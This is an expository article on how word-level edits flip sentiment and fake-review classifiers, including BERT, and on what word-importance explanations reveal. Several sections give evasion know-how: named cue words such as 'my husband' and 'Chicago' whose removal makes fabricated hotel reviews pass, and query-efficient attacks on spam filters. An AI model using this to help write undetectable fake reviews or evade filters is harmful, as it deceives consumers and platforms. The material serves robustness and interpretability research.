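# Word-level edits against sentiment and deception classifiers, and what they show about the features the models learned

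## The classifiers, the edits and the explanations

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "genuine" or "fake" for a hotel review. Changing a few words can change the label, even when a human reader would say the text still tells the same story. One fake review in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) opens "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary". The paper calls such reviews deceptive opinion spam, meaning invented opinions written to sound authentic. Suppose a classifier labels this review fake, and an editor then replaces "My husband and I" with "We". In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to fool such classifiers and gave this replacement as an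 example of a permitted edit.

The edit leaves the hotel, the stay and the praise unchanged, and the review is still invented. If the label changes to "genuine", the wording must be the cause, because it is the only difference between the two texts. Accuracy on test reviews cannot show this. If fake reviewers happen to mention husbands more often than real guests do, a classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on those mentions. A changed label reveals that reliance, but it also shows people how to write fakes that pass. An unchanged label is weaker evidence, since other words may have outweighed the ones the editor removed.

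Developers often publish explanations with a classifier's verdicts, usually as scores for words. If words like "husband" have large scores, anyone who sees the scores may learn how to change the verdict. Whether explanations reveal exploitable features depends on the kind of classifier, the kind of edit and how the explanation is computed.

### Sentiment and deception

Sentiment analysis sorts texts by whether the writer expresses a positive or negative attitude toward some object (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*). The texts are usually reviews of films and businesses. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes three common collections: single sentences about films, averaging about 20 words; whole film reviews, averaging 215 words; and reviews from the business site Yelp, averaging 152 words, in which one or two stars count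 as negative and four or five as positive.

Deception detection covers a more varied set of texts, including fake hotel reviews, invented stories about the writer's own life, fake news articles, and phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into giving away passwords or money. Unlike a review's sentiment, which is expressed in the text, its genuineness depends on where the review came from.

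People find it easy to judge a review's sentiment but very hard to judge whether it is deceptive. Three students who judged 160 hotel reviews for Ott and colleagues were right between 53% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also tended to believe the reviews, and one of them called fewer than 12% deceptive, although half were. Such low accuracy is typical. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covering 24,483 judges, in which people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy. Readers can therefore check whether an edit has spoiled a film review's sentiment, but they can't reliably tell whether an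 edited hotel review still has the features of a fake one.

### From words to a score

A bag-of-words model ignores word order. It represents each text as a row of numbers, one for each distinct word in the training texts, showing how often that word occurs in the text. "The staff were rude, not the guests" and "The guests were rude, not the staff" produce identical rows. Some versions also count pairs or triples of adjacent words, which preserves a little of the order.

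Raw counts give too much room to words such as "the". The usual remedy is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's count by a factor that grows with the word's rarity. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out, a word that occurs in n of the collection's N documents has the factor

v = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1.

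In a collection of 999 reviews, a word that occurs in all of them has a factor of 1, and a word that occurs in 99 has a factor of about 3.3. The program multiplies each word's count by its factor, then divides every product by the square root of the sum of the squared products, which puts long and short texts on the same scale. Deleting "husband" sets that word's value to zero and, because of the division, slightly raises the values of all the remaining words.

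Logistic regression turns these values into a verdict. Training on labelled examples produces a weight w for each word, positive if the word counts as evidence for a class and negative if it counts against, plus a constant b. For a new text with values x, the model computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score z is the log-odds of the class, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of the class. A score of zero means the two labels are equally likely, and the sign of the score determines the label. The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted label.

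Jurafsky and Martin classify a film review using six hand-made features instead of a full vocabulary. The review contains three words from a list of positive words, weighted 2.5 each, and two from a list of negative words, weighted −5 each. With the other features included, the score is 0.833 and the probability of "positive" is 0.70. Replacing "great", which describes the cast, with a word of praise that isn't on the list lowers the score by 2.5 to −1.667 and the probability to 0.16. The label flips, although the reviewer's opinion of the film is the same.

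The curve that converts scores to probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Lowering a score by one point moves the probability from 0.62 to 0.38 if the score starts at 0.5, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 if it starts at 4. An edit that barely changes a probability near 0 or 1 may therefore have removed as much evidence as one that changes the predicted label in a borderline case.

### BERT

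A transformer classifier works on the whole sequence of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the model that much of the research on word-level edits has used since. A splitter first divides the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into sub-words, so "overpriced" might become "over" and "priced". A list of numbers, 768 in the smaller version of BERT, then encodes each piece and its position in the text.

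The model then combines information from the pieces through a mechanism called attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) describes compactly. For each piece, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the piece's query with the keys of all the pieces and converts the results into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. It uses these weights to average the values, adds the average to the piece's old numbers and applies a further nonlinear step to produce the piece's new representation. The smaller BERT repeats this through twelve layers. "Rude" after "never" therefore ends up with different numbers from "rude" after "very". Because the weights must sum to 1, every word that an editor inserts takes some weight away from the others.

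BERT's training has two stages. In pre-training, on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the pieces in each sequence, masked most of them, and adjusted the model until it predicted the originals well from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task using far fewer, labeled texts. Every text starts with a special marker, whose final representation feeds a new output layer that produces one number per label. Fine-tuning adjusts this layer and all the existing parameters, of which the smaller version has 110 million. With two labels, the difference between the two output numbers is again the log-odds, so "score" and "confidence" mean the same for BERT as for logistic regression, although BERT has no fixed weight for a word such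 as "husband".

Jurafsky and Martin note that developers can now prompt a large language model for a label instead of training or fine-tuning a classifier.

### Edits and the people who make them

A word-level edit replaces, deletes or inserts whole words. The term excludes deliberate misspellings and reviews rewritten from scratch. A label-preserving edit, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a classifier that changes its prediction makes an error. Such errors reveal that the classifier relies on words that should not matter. A label-reversing edit changes the correct answer by changing as few words as possible, as when "a great cast" becomes "an awful cast". A classifier that keeps its old prediction after this edit is neglecting words that should matter. Label-reversing edits suit sentiment much better than deception, because substituting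 words cannot turn an invented stay into a real one.

How hard it is to find a damaging edit depends on what the attacker can see of the target classifier. An attacker who has the weights can read off a bag-of-words model's strongest words, or compute how BERT's score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. An attacker who sees only predictions and confidence, the setting Jin and colleagues adopt, can delete words one at a time and watch how the confidence changes. An attacker who sees only the label learns the least, because most single-word changes leave the label the same and don't show how close they came to changing it. Explanations can give attackers information they would otherwise lack. For example, publishing the coefficients of a logistic regression reveals its weights.

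An edit that changes the classifier's prediction counts only if the edited text also meets other conditions, since replacing the whole review would change the prediction too. Jin and colleagues require that people still give the text the same label, that it mean the same as the original, and that it read as natural and grammatical. Their program uses a similarity measure in place of human judgment of meaning, and accepts an edited text only if its similarity to the original exceeds a threshold. Arora and colleagues set a looser rule for hotel reviews. Their editors had to keep the experience of the stay and the review's positive, negative or mixed stance, but could paraphrase, remove or change anything irrelevant to these. They could not, for example, add a remark about unfriendly staff.

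An edit can pass one standard and fail the other. "We" drops the information that the writer has a husband, so a strict reader could say that the meaning has changed, but the rule for hotel reviews allows it. The looser rule makes sense for deception, where asking readers to confirm the label would tell an experimenter almost nothing. It also permits more edits, so a flipped label under that rule is weaker evidence of a fragile classifier than one under strict synonymy.

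### What an explanation contains

A local explanation gives each word in a text a value for its contribution to that text's prediction. A global explanation describes what the classifier relies on across texts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that the two can differ, since a feature can matter greatly overall but hardly at all in a given case, or the reverse.

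For logistic regression, both local and global explanations come from the coefficients. Each word contributes wⱼxⱼ, its weight times its value, to a text's score, and these products plus the constant add up to the score exactly. Sorting the vocabulary by weight gives a global explanation, and the words at the two ends of the list are the cue words for the two classes.

BERT offers no such table, so a local explanation needs a further method. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues devised, treats the classifier as a sealed box. The program makes thousands of variants of the review, 5,000 by default, with randomly chosen words deleted from each. It records the classifier's probability for every variant and fits a small linear model that predicts this probability from the words still present. The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

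Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)²,

apart from a penalty that keeps the model simple. Here yᵢ is the probability for variant i, zᵢ is a row of ones and zeros marking which words survive, and πᵢ is a weight that favours variants close to the original. The coefficients are the explanation.

LIME treats a variant as fairly close to the original review even when many of its words are gone. In the default text version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the program first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, so the average variant lacks about half of the review's vocabulary. By their formula, a variant missing half its words still has a weight of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the intact review. A LIME coefficient therefore describes a word's average effect in heavily cut versions of the text. Swapping one word in an otherwise intact review may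 have a different effect. Mardaoui and Garreau also know of no principled way to set how quickly the weights fall as more words are deleted, and a different setting can even reverse the sign of a word's coefficient.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, need the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output F changes as one input number changes. Because F can be flat at the text itself even where the number matters, the method adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting point x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

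IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For text, the inputs are the numbers that represent each piece, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros. A word's value is the sum of its numbers' values. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral, and the values of all the words add up to the difference between the output at the text and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no possible review corresponds to this baseline, but they defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

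These computations nearly agree on a linear function. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline return wⱼxⱼ, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficient is approximately the same product. On BERT the results can differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such disagreements to choices built into the methods, including the baseline, the path from it, and how words are removed. They argue that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement about a review reflects those choices and is little evidence about the model.

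To explain BERT globally, Arora and colleagues trained a second model, a linear bag-of-words student, to reproduce BERT's predictions instead of the true labels, and took the cue words from the student's weights. The list is only as reliable as the student's imitation of BERT, but its cue words for the genuine class give an editor words to add. A local explanation scores and highlights only words already in the review, so it may mark "husband" for removal but cannot suggest adding "We".

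## What theory says one word can do to each kind of model

An editor who knows the weights of a linear bag-of-words model can calculate in advance which edits will change the label. With a transformer, the effect of deleting "husband" depends on the rest of the review, so no fixed list of word weights can predict it exactly. Such a list may still work well for an editor who only wants to change the label, because predicting a label is easier than predicting a score.

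### The fewest edits that change a linear model's label

Consider a linear model that records only whether each word is present. Its score for the class "fake" is a constant plus the weights of the words in the review:

z = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Suppose z is positive, so the model labels the review fake. Each permitted edit lowers the score by some amount r. Deleting a word lowers it by that word's weight. Inserting a word lowers it only if the word's weight is negative. Replacing one word with another lowers it by the old weight minus the new one. As long as the edits are independent, meaning that no edit prevents another or alters its effect, the reductions add up. With the reductions sorted from largest to smallest, the number of edits needed to get the label "genuine" is the smallest k for which

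r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ > z.

The k edits with the largest reductions lower the score at least as much as any other set of k edits, so if they fail, every set of k edits fails.

In an invented example, b is 0 and a fake review contains eight words with non-zero weights: "my" (0.9), "husband" (0.7), "Chicago" (1.1), "luxury" (0.5), "experience" (0.4), "bathroom" (−0.6), "small" (−0.5) and "floor" (−0.5). The weights add up to 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the review is fake. The editor considers deleting "Chicago" and replacing "my husband and I" with "we", which has a weight of −0.1. The replacement lowers the score by 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7.

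| Version of the review | Score | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 88% |
| "Chicago" deleted | 0.9 | 71% |
| "We" for "my husband and I" | 0.3 | 57% |
| Both edits | −0.8 | 31% |

Neither edit is enough alone, but together they change the label. The number of edits needed depends on what counts as one edit. If the editor may only delete single words, the three largest reductions in the score are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. Deleting "Chicago" and "my" brings the score to zero, which is a tie, so the editor needs a third deletion to change the label.

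The editor can also remove a word's weight from the score by replacing the word with a synonym that never occurred in the training reviews. Such a synonym has no weight, because training fixes the model's vocabulary. If "sumptuous" is one, replacing "luxury" with it lowers the score by 0.5, the same as deleting "luxury". A human reader still sees the praise, but it no longer adds to the score. BERT has no exact equivalent, because its splitter breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces that all have their own numbers.

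TF-IDF complicates the arithmetic a little. Write uⱼ for a word's value before the division that puts long and short texts on the same scale, and L for the divisor. The score is then

z = b + (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ) / L.

Deleting a word removes its product from the sum and also shrinks L. If b is zero, dividing by L cannot change the sign of the score, so the rule for the fewest deletions still holds, with the products wⱼuⱼ in place of the weights. Deleting a neutral word does raise the confidence, though, because it pushes the score further from zero. If b is not zero, the edits are no longer quite independent, and padding a review with neutral words moves its score towards b. These effects are small in a long review. In a review of 100 distinct words with equal u's, deleting one raises the values of the others by about 0.5%. Edits also interact in models that count pairs of adjacent words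 as well as single words, because replacing one word alters both pairs that contain it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the same ranking argument to prove that a program can always find the smallest change to a linear model's input that changes its output in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper also proves that the problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks that stack layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them. No polynomial-time method solves every case of an NP-complete problem unless P equals NP.

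That describes the worst case, and an attacker can usually accept an imperfect answer. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, edits have diminishing returns on some neural text classifiers, so each edit adds less when more are already in place. A greedy search, which makes the most helpful edit at each step, then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the effect of the best set of the same size. On a linear model with independent edits, a greedy search finds the best set.

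### Finding cheap edits without seeing the weights

An attacker can get close to the minimum number of changes on a linear model even without knowing its weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who sees only the label of each text submitted. The attacker starts with one text that the classifier flags and one that it lets through, and tries to get an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch, past the classifier with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek call an attack efficient if the number of submissions grows at most polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier.

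If the features are continuous, the attacker can measure a feature's relative weight by varying it gradually until the label changes. The attacker then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this method can bring the cost as close to the minimum as the attacker likes.

Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. Even so, the attacker can find a text that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a text that already gets through and lists every word in which it differs from the message they would ideally send. They undo these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the label unchanged, then try to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. The search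 ends when neither step works.

To see why this guarantees a factor of two, suppose that the best solution has m changes and that the search has stopped with more than 2m. Each of the attacker's changes is necessary, so dropping any one leaves 2m or more that fall short of the required reduction in score. If 2m of these are divided into m pairs, at least one pair contributes less than 1/m of the required reduction. The best solution achieves the whole reduction with m changes, so at least one of its changes contributes 1/m or more. Replacing the weak pair with that change would still achieve the required reduction with one fewer change, so the search could not have stopped. The full proof also covers changes that the two solutions share.

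The result assumes that the classifier is linear, that the attacker knows which features it uses, and that every change is equally undesirable to the attacker. It also assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of words, readable or not, and that the classifier stays the same throughout. Lowd and Meek call part of this an idealisation. Treating all changes as equally undesirable fits hotel reviews poorly, because the writer loses almost nothing by deleting "Chicago", while inserting "small bathroom" may break the rule against changing the experience of the stay.

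Lowd and Meek tried the method on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression), an attacker with 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 10 changes and 119,000 queries. Half the successful attacks exceeded the minimum number of changes by no more than 17%, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median was 12 changes and about 10,000 queries. These figures leave out the 27.6% of runs in which the attacker never found a first word whose change altered the label. Lowd and Meek's separate "good word" experiments on spam filters showed that knowledge of the subject reduces the number of queries further.

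Keeping a linear filter's weights secret therefore slows an attack but doesn't prevent it. Publishing them, as a global explanation does, lets the attacker skip thousands of queries. This matters most when queries are limited, as they can be on a website that detects thousands of near-identical reviews. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning a region without dents or holes, but BERT is not guaranteed to divide reviews this way.

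### Why attention does not add words up

A score is additive if it equals a constant plus one number for each word, where each number can depend only on the word and its position. Leemann and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer without position information cannot compute an additive score for all texts up to a given length, unless the score never changes or depends only on the first word.

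The proof feeds the model texts that consist of one repeated word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. In a single layer, the score depends on the numbers for the word at the position where the model reads its answer, and on the attention average at that position. Without position information, all copies of "perfect" have the same query, key and value. Every comparison between a query and a key gives the same result s, so with k copies each one receives the attention weight

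eˢ / (k × eˢ) = 1/k.

The attention average is then k × (1/k) × v = v, the value of a single "perfect", for any number of copies k. Both inputs to the final step are the same for every k, so the score is too. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 can't reproduce this, because its score rises by 1.5 with every copy. Adding layers doesn't change the result, because the first layer outputs the same numbers for every copy and every k, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

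The proof compares texts of different lengths. Among texts of the same length, a transformer can be perfectly additive. If all its attention weights are equal, it averages the words' values, and that average is their sum divided by a constant. The result therefore applies more directly to inserting and deleting words than to replacing one word with another.

It also depends on two simplifications that do not hold for BERT. BERT's position numbers make the copies of "perfect" differ, and its opening marker, which Leemann and colleagues treat as an ordinary word, takes a share of the attention. If attention is spread evenly, the marker receives half of it when one "perfect" follows and a quarter when three do, so repeating the word changes the mixture. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, use this effect in a transformer that counts the ones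 in a string of zeros and ones. The transformer stores the share of ones, k/n, and the marker's share, 1/n. Dividing the first by the second gives the count, k, so a network with enough capacity could in principle recover a sum from an average.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a model such as GPT-2, in which each word attends only to itself and earlier words, can recover every word's position even when the position numbers are removed. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) argues that models like BERT, in which each word attends to words on both sides, should be unable to do this.

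Leemann and colleagues reply that a real model would have to undo the attention step's normalisation for every possible text. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and they argue that a network of BERT's size could not represent so many cases. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a network that had learned to divide two numbers would not need to memorise each text. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models behave additively.

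Leemann and colleagues built a test in which a text's true score was the sum of its word weights. They gave ten words fixed weights, from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect", and generated random texts averaging 15 words. They labelled each text at random, with probabilities set by its total weight. They then trained unmodified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with their position embeddings included. When they fed these models more and more copies of "perfect", the scores stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers. Simple fully connected networks came close to the correct straight line. One four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, although the true scores were 1.5 and 3.0. It scored "worst perfect" correctly at 0.0.

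Fewer than one in 30,000 of the generated training texts would have had under five words, so part of the failure on these short texts may come from unfamiliar input. Leemann and colleagues made a fairer comparison on new texts generated in the same way as the training data. A linear model fitted to the scores of a one-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.26, so it typically missed by about half a point of log-odds. The two-number model that they propose instead had an error of 0.07. With twelve layers, the error was 0.45 for the linear model and 0.19 for the two-number model. Addition therefore only roughly approximates these transformers, and the two-number model is more accurate.

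### A value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues call their alternative SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each word a value v and an importance s. The value is the score that the word would produce on its own. The importance determines how much of the total weight the word takes when others are present. The score of a text is the weighted average

F = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, where αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

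In an invented example, "great" has value 3 and importance 2, "film" has value 0 and importance 0, and "dull" has value −2 and importance 3. In "great film", "great" has a weight of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88, so the score is 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. Adding "dull" lowers the weight of "great" to 0.26 and gives "dull" a weight of 0.71. The score drops to −0.63, although the three values add up to +1.

| Text | Sum of values | SLALOM score |
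|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 3 |
| great film | 3 | 2.64 |
| great dull film | 1 | −0.63 |
| great dull | 1 | −0.66 |

The neutral word "film" also has an effect. Deleting it from "great film" raises the score by 0.36, because it no longer dilutes "great". Deleting it from "great dull film" lowers the score by 0.02, because there it was diluting a negative average. In general, deleting word i changes the score by

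αᵢ(F − vᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ),

so the score moves away from the deleted word's value, and the size and direction of the move depend on the rest of the text. No single number for "film" can describe both deletions.

This limits what we can learn from explanations that give each word one number. Such explanations remain standard for transformers. Sarpong and Commey name two standard methods: attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, and relevance propagation, which passes the score for a class backward through the network while conserving the total. Shares that add up to the score describe the intact review, so deleting a word with a share of 0.4 may not lower the score by 0.4, and deleting two words may not change it by the sum of their separate effects.

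Leemann and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing up to ten random words or word pieces from real reviews and comparing the predicted and actual changes in score. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best competitor, relevance propagation. Its advantage shrank or vanished when the methods only had to rank words by influence. One test of ranking deletes the top-ranked words first and measures how far the prediction falls, so higher results are better. For BERT on film reviews, the version of SLALOM that best predicted score changes got 0.90, while LIME and SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many subsets of the other words, both got 0.88. On Yelp reviews, the same version of SLALOM got only 0.67, against 0.86 for SHAP. An attacker who wants to know which words to delete first therefore loses little by using a single number per word.

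### What still follows for labels

SLALOM itself shows why a non-additive score can go with additive labels. Its score is a fraction:

F = (e^(s₁)v₁ + … + e^(sₙ)vₙ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The denominator is positive, so only the numerator determines the sign of the score and therefore the label. The numerator is a sum with one number, eˢv, per word. In the example these numbers are 22.2 for "great", 0 for "film" and −40.2 for "dull". "Great film" totals 22.2, and adding "dull" changes the total to −18.0. A linear bag-of-words model with these weights would assign every text the same label as SLALOM, although its scores and confidence would differ. The rule for the fewest edits also applies to SLALOM, with eˢv in place of the weight.

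Leemann and colleagues use the same product to rank words, and present it as the effect of slightly reducing a word's presence. But they derive α(v − F) for that effect, which is not zero for "film". The product decides labels exactly under SLALOM but only approximates changes in score.

Their theorem therefore does not rule out a linear student that reproduces most of BERT's labels, even if the student cannot match BERT's scores. The closer BERT is to SLALOM, the better a student could do. BERT can differ from SLALOM by using context, whereas SLALOM gives "dull" the same value after "not" as after "very". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

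Attention's averaging might also seem to protect long reviews, where each word has many competitors. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that replacing one word, other than the one at the position where the model reads its answer, changes the final numbers there by at most a constant divided by the length of the text. The constant depends on the trained parameters and can be enormous. Suppose that the raw comparisons between queries and keys range from −A to A. The proof then allows one word in a text of n words to take an attention weight of up to

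1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2A)).

For a 215-word film review, this is about 3% if A is 1 and 99% if A is 5. The bound is informative only for very long texts or for models with small parameters, and the paper warns that its results are not conclusive about practical systems.

A tiny change in score can also change a label. Chiang and Cholak's transformer decides whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so changing any symbol reverses the correct answer. It was right on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. On long strings its score stays close to zero, as the bound requires, but always has the correct sign. Chiang and Cholak also prove that layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside transformers, can magnify these differences until the model is highly confident. The proof leaves out the small constant that real programs add to avoid dividing by zero. In practice transformers fail to learn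 this counting task from examples, so the construction shows what the architecture permits and does not describe a typical sentiment classifier.

Leemann and colleagues give a small demonstration on a trained classifier, a BERT model that recognises sentiment. They computed SLALOM scores for about 1,200 words and word pieces from 15 film reviews. Among those with an importance above 2, they found several with strongly negative values that are not plainly negative in meaning, including "anyway", "somehow", "probably", "however" and "surprised". They then added some of these words to a positive review, and four small modifications changed its label to negative without essentially altering its content. The scores therefore revealed words that an editor could exploit. But Leemann and colleagues made the edits by hand on a single review, and they did not test whether a list with one number per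 word would have worked as well.

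## Which words separate genuine from fake reviews, and where they stop working

Researchers can look for exploitable words without editing any reviews. They train a linear model on labelled reviews and examine its weights, or count which words appear more often in each class. For fake reviews, much of this work uses one collection of hotel reviews, and some of its strongest cue words may reflect how the researchers gathered the texts more than they reflect lying.

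### Sixteen hundred hotel reviews

Ott and colleagues collected fake reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where they paid 400 workers in the United States a dollar each to write one review. They gave each worker the name and website of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They asked the workers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review in a customer's voice. Workers took eight minutes on average.

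The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, which had 6,977 reviews of the same hotels. Ott and colleagues kept only five-star English reviews of at least 150 characters and dropped those by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake. From the remaining 2,124, they chose 400 that matched the fake reviews in length.

*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) then added 400 fake negative reviews from the same marketplace and 400 genuine one- and two-star reviews from several websites. People found the negative fakes slightly easier to spot. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports human accuracy of 61% on negative reviews and 57% on positive ones.

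Classifiers did far better. Ott and colleagues trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) on the positive reviews. Like logistic regression, a linear SVM gives each word a weight, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. With single words as features, the SVM was right 88.4% of the time, and adding pairs of adjacent words raised this to 89.6%. An SVM using only the frequency of each part of speech reached 73.0%. Another reached 76.8% using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that sorts about 4,500 keywords into 80 categories such as family, space and positive emotion.

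Ott and colleagues always tested a classifier on hotels absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about one hotel. But all 20 hotels are in Chicago and all the fake reviews were written in response to the same request, so this test cannot reveal patterns shared across the whole collection.

### The cue words and the reasons offered for them

The table shows some of the strongest features in two of these SVMs. One uses words, word pairs and LIWC categories, and the other uses only LIWC categories.

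| | Evidence for "fake" | Evidence for "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "Chicago", "Hilton", "hotel" | "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small", "on" |
| People | "I", "my", "husband", "my husband" | the LIWC category for "we" |
| The trip and its comforts | "business", "vacation", "luxury", "experience", "spa" | "helpful" |
| Punctuation | exclamation marks | dashes, brackets, dollar signs |

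"My husband and I" contains four of the 15 strongest features for "fake" in the larger model: "I", "my", "husband" and the pair "my husband". Replacing the phrase with "we" removes all four. A pair can also count in the opposite direction from a word it contains. For example, "hotel" counts towards "fake", but "the hotel" counts towards "genuine".

Ott and colleagues use a psychological theory called reality monitoring to explain why genuine reviews contain more words for place. The theory holds that memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than invented ones. A reviewer who has never seen the bathroom has little to say about its size, and writes about companions and the purpose of the trip instead. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) similarly explains that "Chicago" suggests a fake review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city,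 while a real guest would name particular places.

Other cues contradicted earlier research. Psychologists had found that liars say "I" less often, and thought this was because liars distance themselves from the lie. The fake hotel reviews used "I" more, and Ott and colleagues speculate that the writers were stressing their own presence to seem credible. Earlier work had also linked lying to negative emotion, but these writers had been told to imagine that their boss wanted a positive review, and their fakes were unusually positive. Both reversals suggest that the cues depend on what the liar is trying to do.

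How the reviews were collected may account for some of the words. Workers describing a hotel they hadn't stayed in could easily have taken "luxury" and "spa" from its website. Ott and colleagues also excluded first-time authors from the genuine reviews, so all of those came from people who had written reviews before, which might explain some of the dashes and brackets. Neither explanation involves lying, and a list of weights cannot rule out either one.

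### What people gain from seeing the weights

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) tested whether people could use such weights to detect fakes. A linear SVM trained on 80% of the 1,600 reviews labelled 87% of the rest correctly. Groups of 80 Mechanical Turk workers then judged reviews, with each worker judging 20. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing which class each word favoured, helped only slightly. Showing the SVM's label raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding shaded highlights to the label raised it to 72.5%.

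Part of that last gain came from people deferring to the SVM. They followed its label in 78.7% of cases when they also saw the real highlights, and in 73.4% when the highlighted words were random.

Lai, Liu and Tan first trained people with written guidelines or worked examples. People then reached about 60% accuracy unaided. Highlighting words in a single colour still brought no significant improvement, but highlighting them in red for "fake" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%, even without the SVM's label. The sign of each word's weight was the useful information, and a writer of fakes also needs it to choose which words to delete and which to add.

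People could use the colours without understanding them. In a smaller interview study, all 12 participants who saw worked examples were confused about why particular words were signs of a fake or genuine review. One had memorised that "my husband", "I" and "Chicago" were signs of deception but could find no "rhyme or reason" for it.

### Lying or the source of the text

The two halves of the hotel dataset differ in honesty, but also in where the texts came from and whether the writers had used what they reviewed. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, separated these differences using smartphone reviews. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a site that finds research participants. Some wrote about phones they had owned, either giving their real opinion or claiming the opposite. Others wrote fake reviews of phones they had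 never owned. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matched as far as possible to the same phones and star ratings.

They trained the same type of classifier, a large set of decision trees, on each comparison. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fake reviews by | Genuine reviews by | Accuracy, positive reviews | Accuracy, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners on Prolific | Owners on Prolific | 60% | 70% |
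| Non-owners on Prolific | Owners on Prolific | 66% | 74% |
| Owners on Prolific | Buyers on Amazon | 87% | 84% |
| Non-owners on Prolific | Buyers on Amazon | 88% | 88% |

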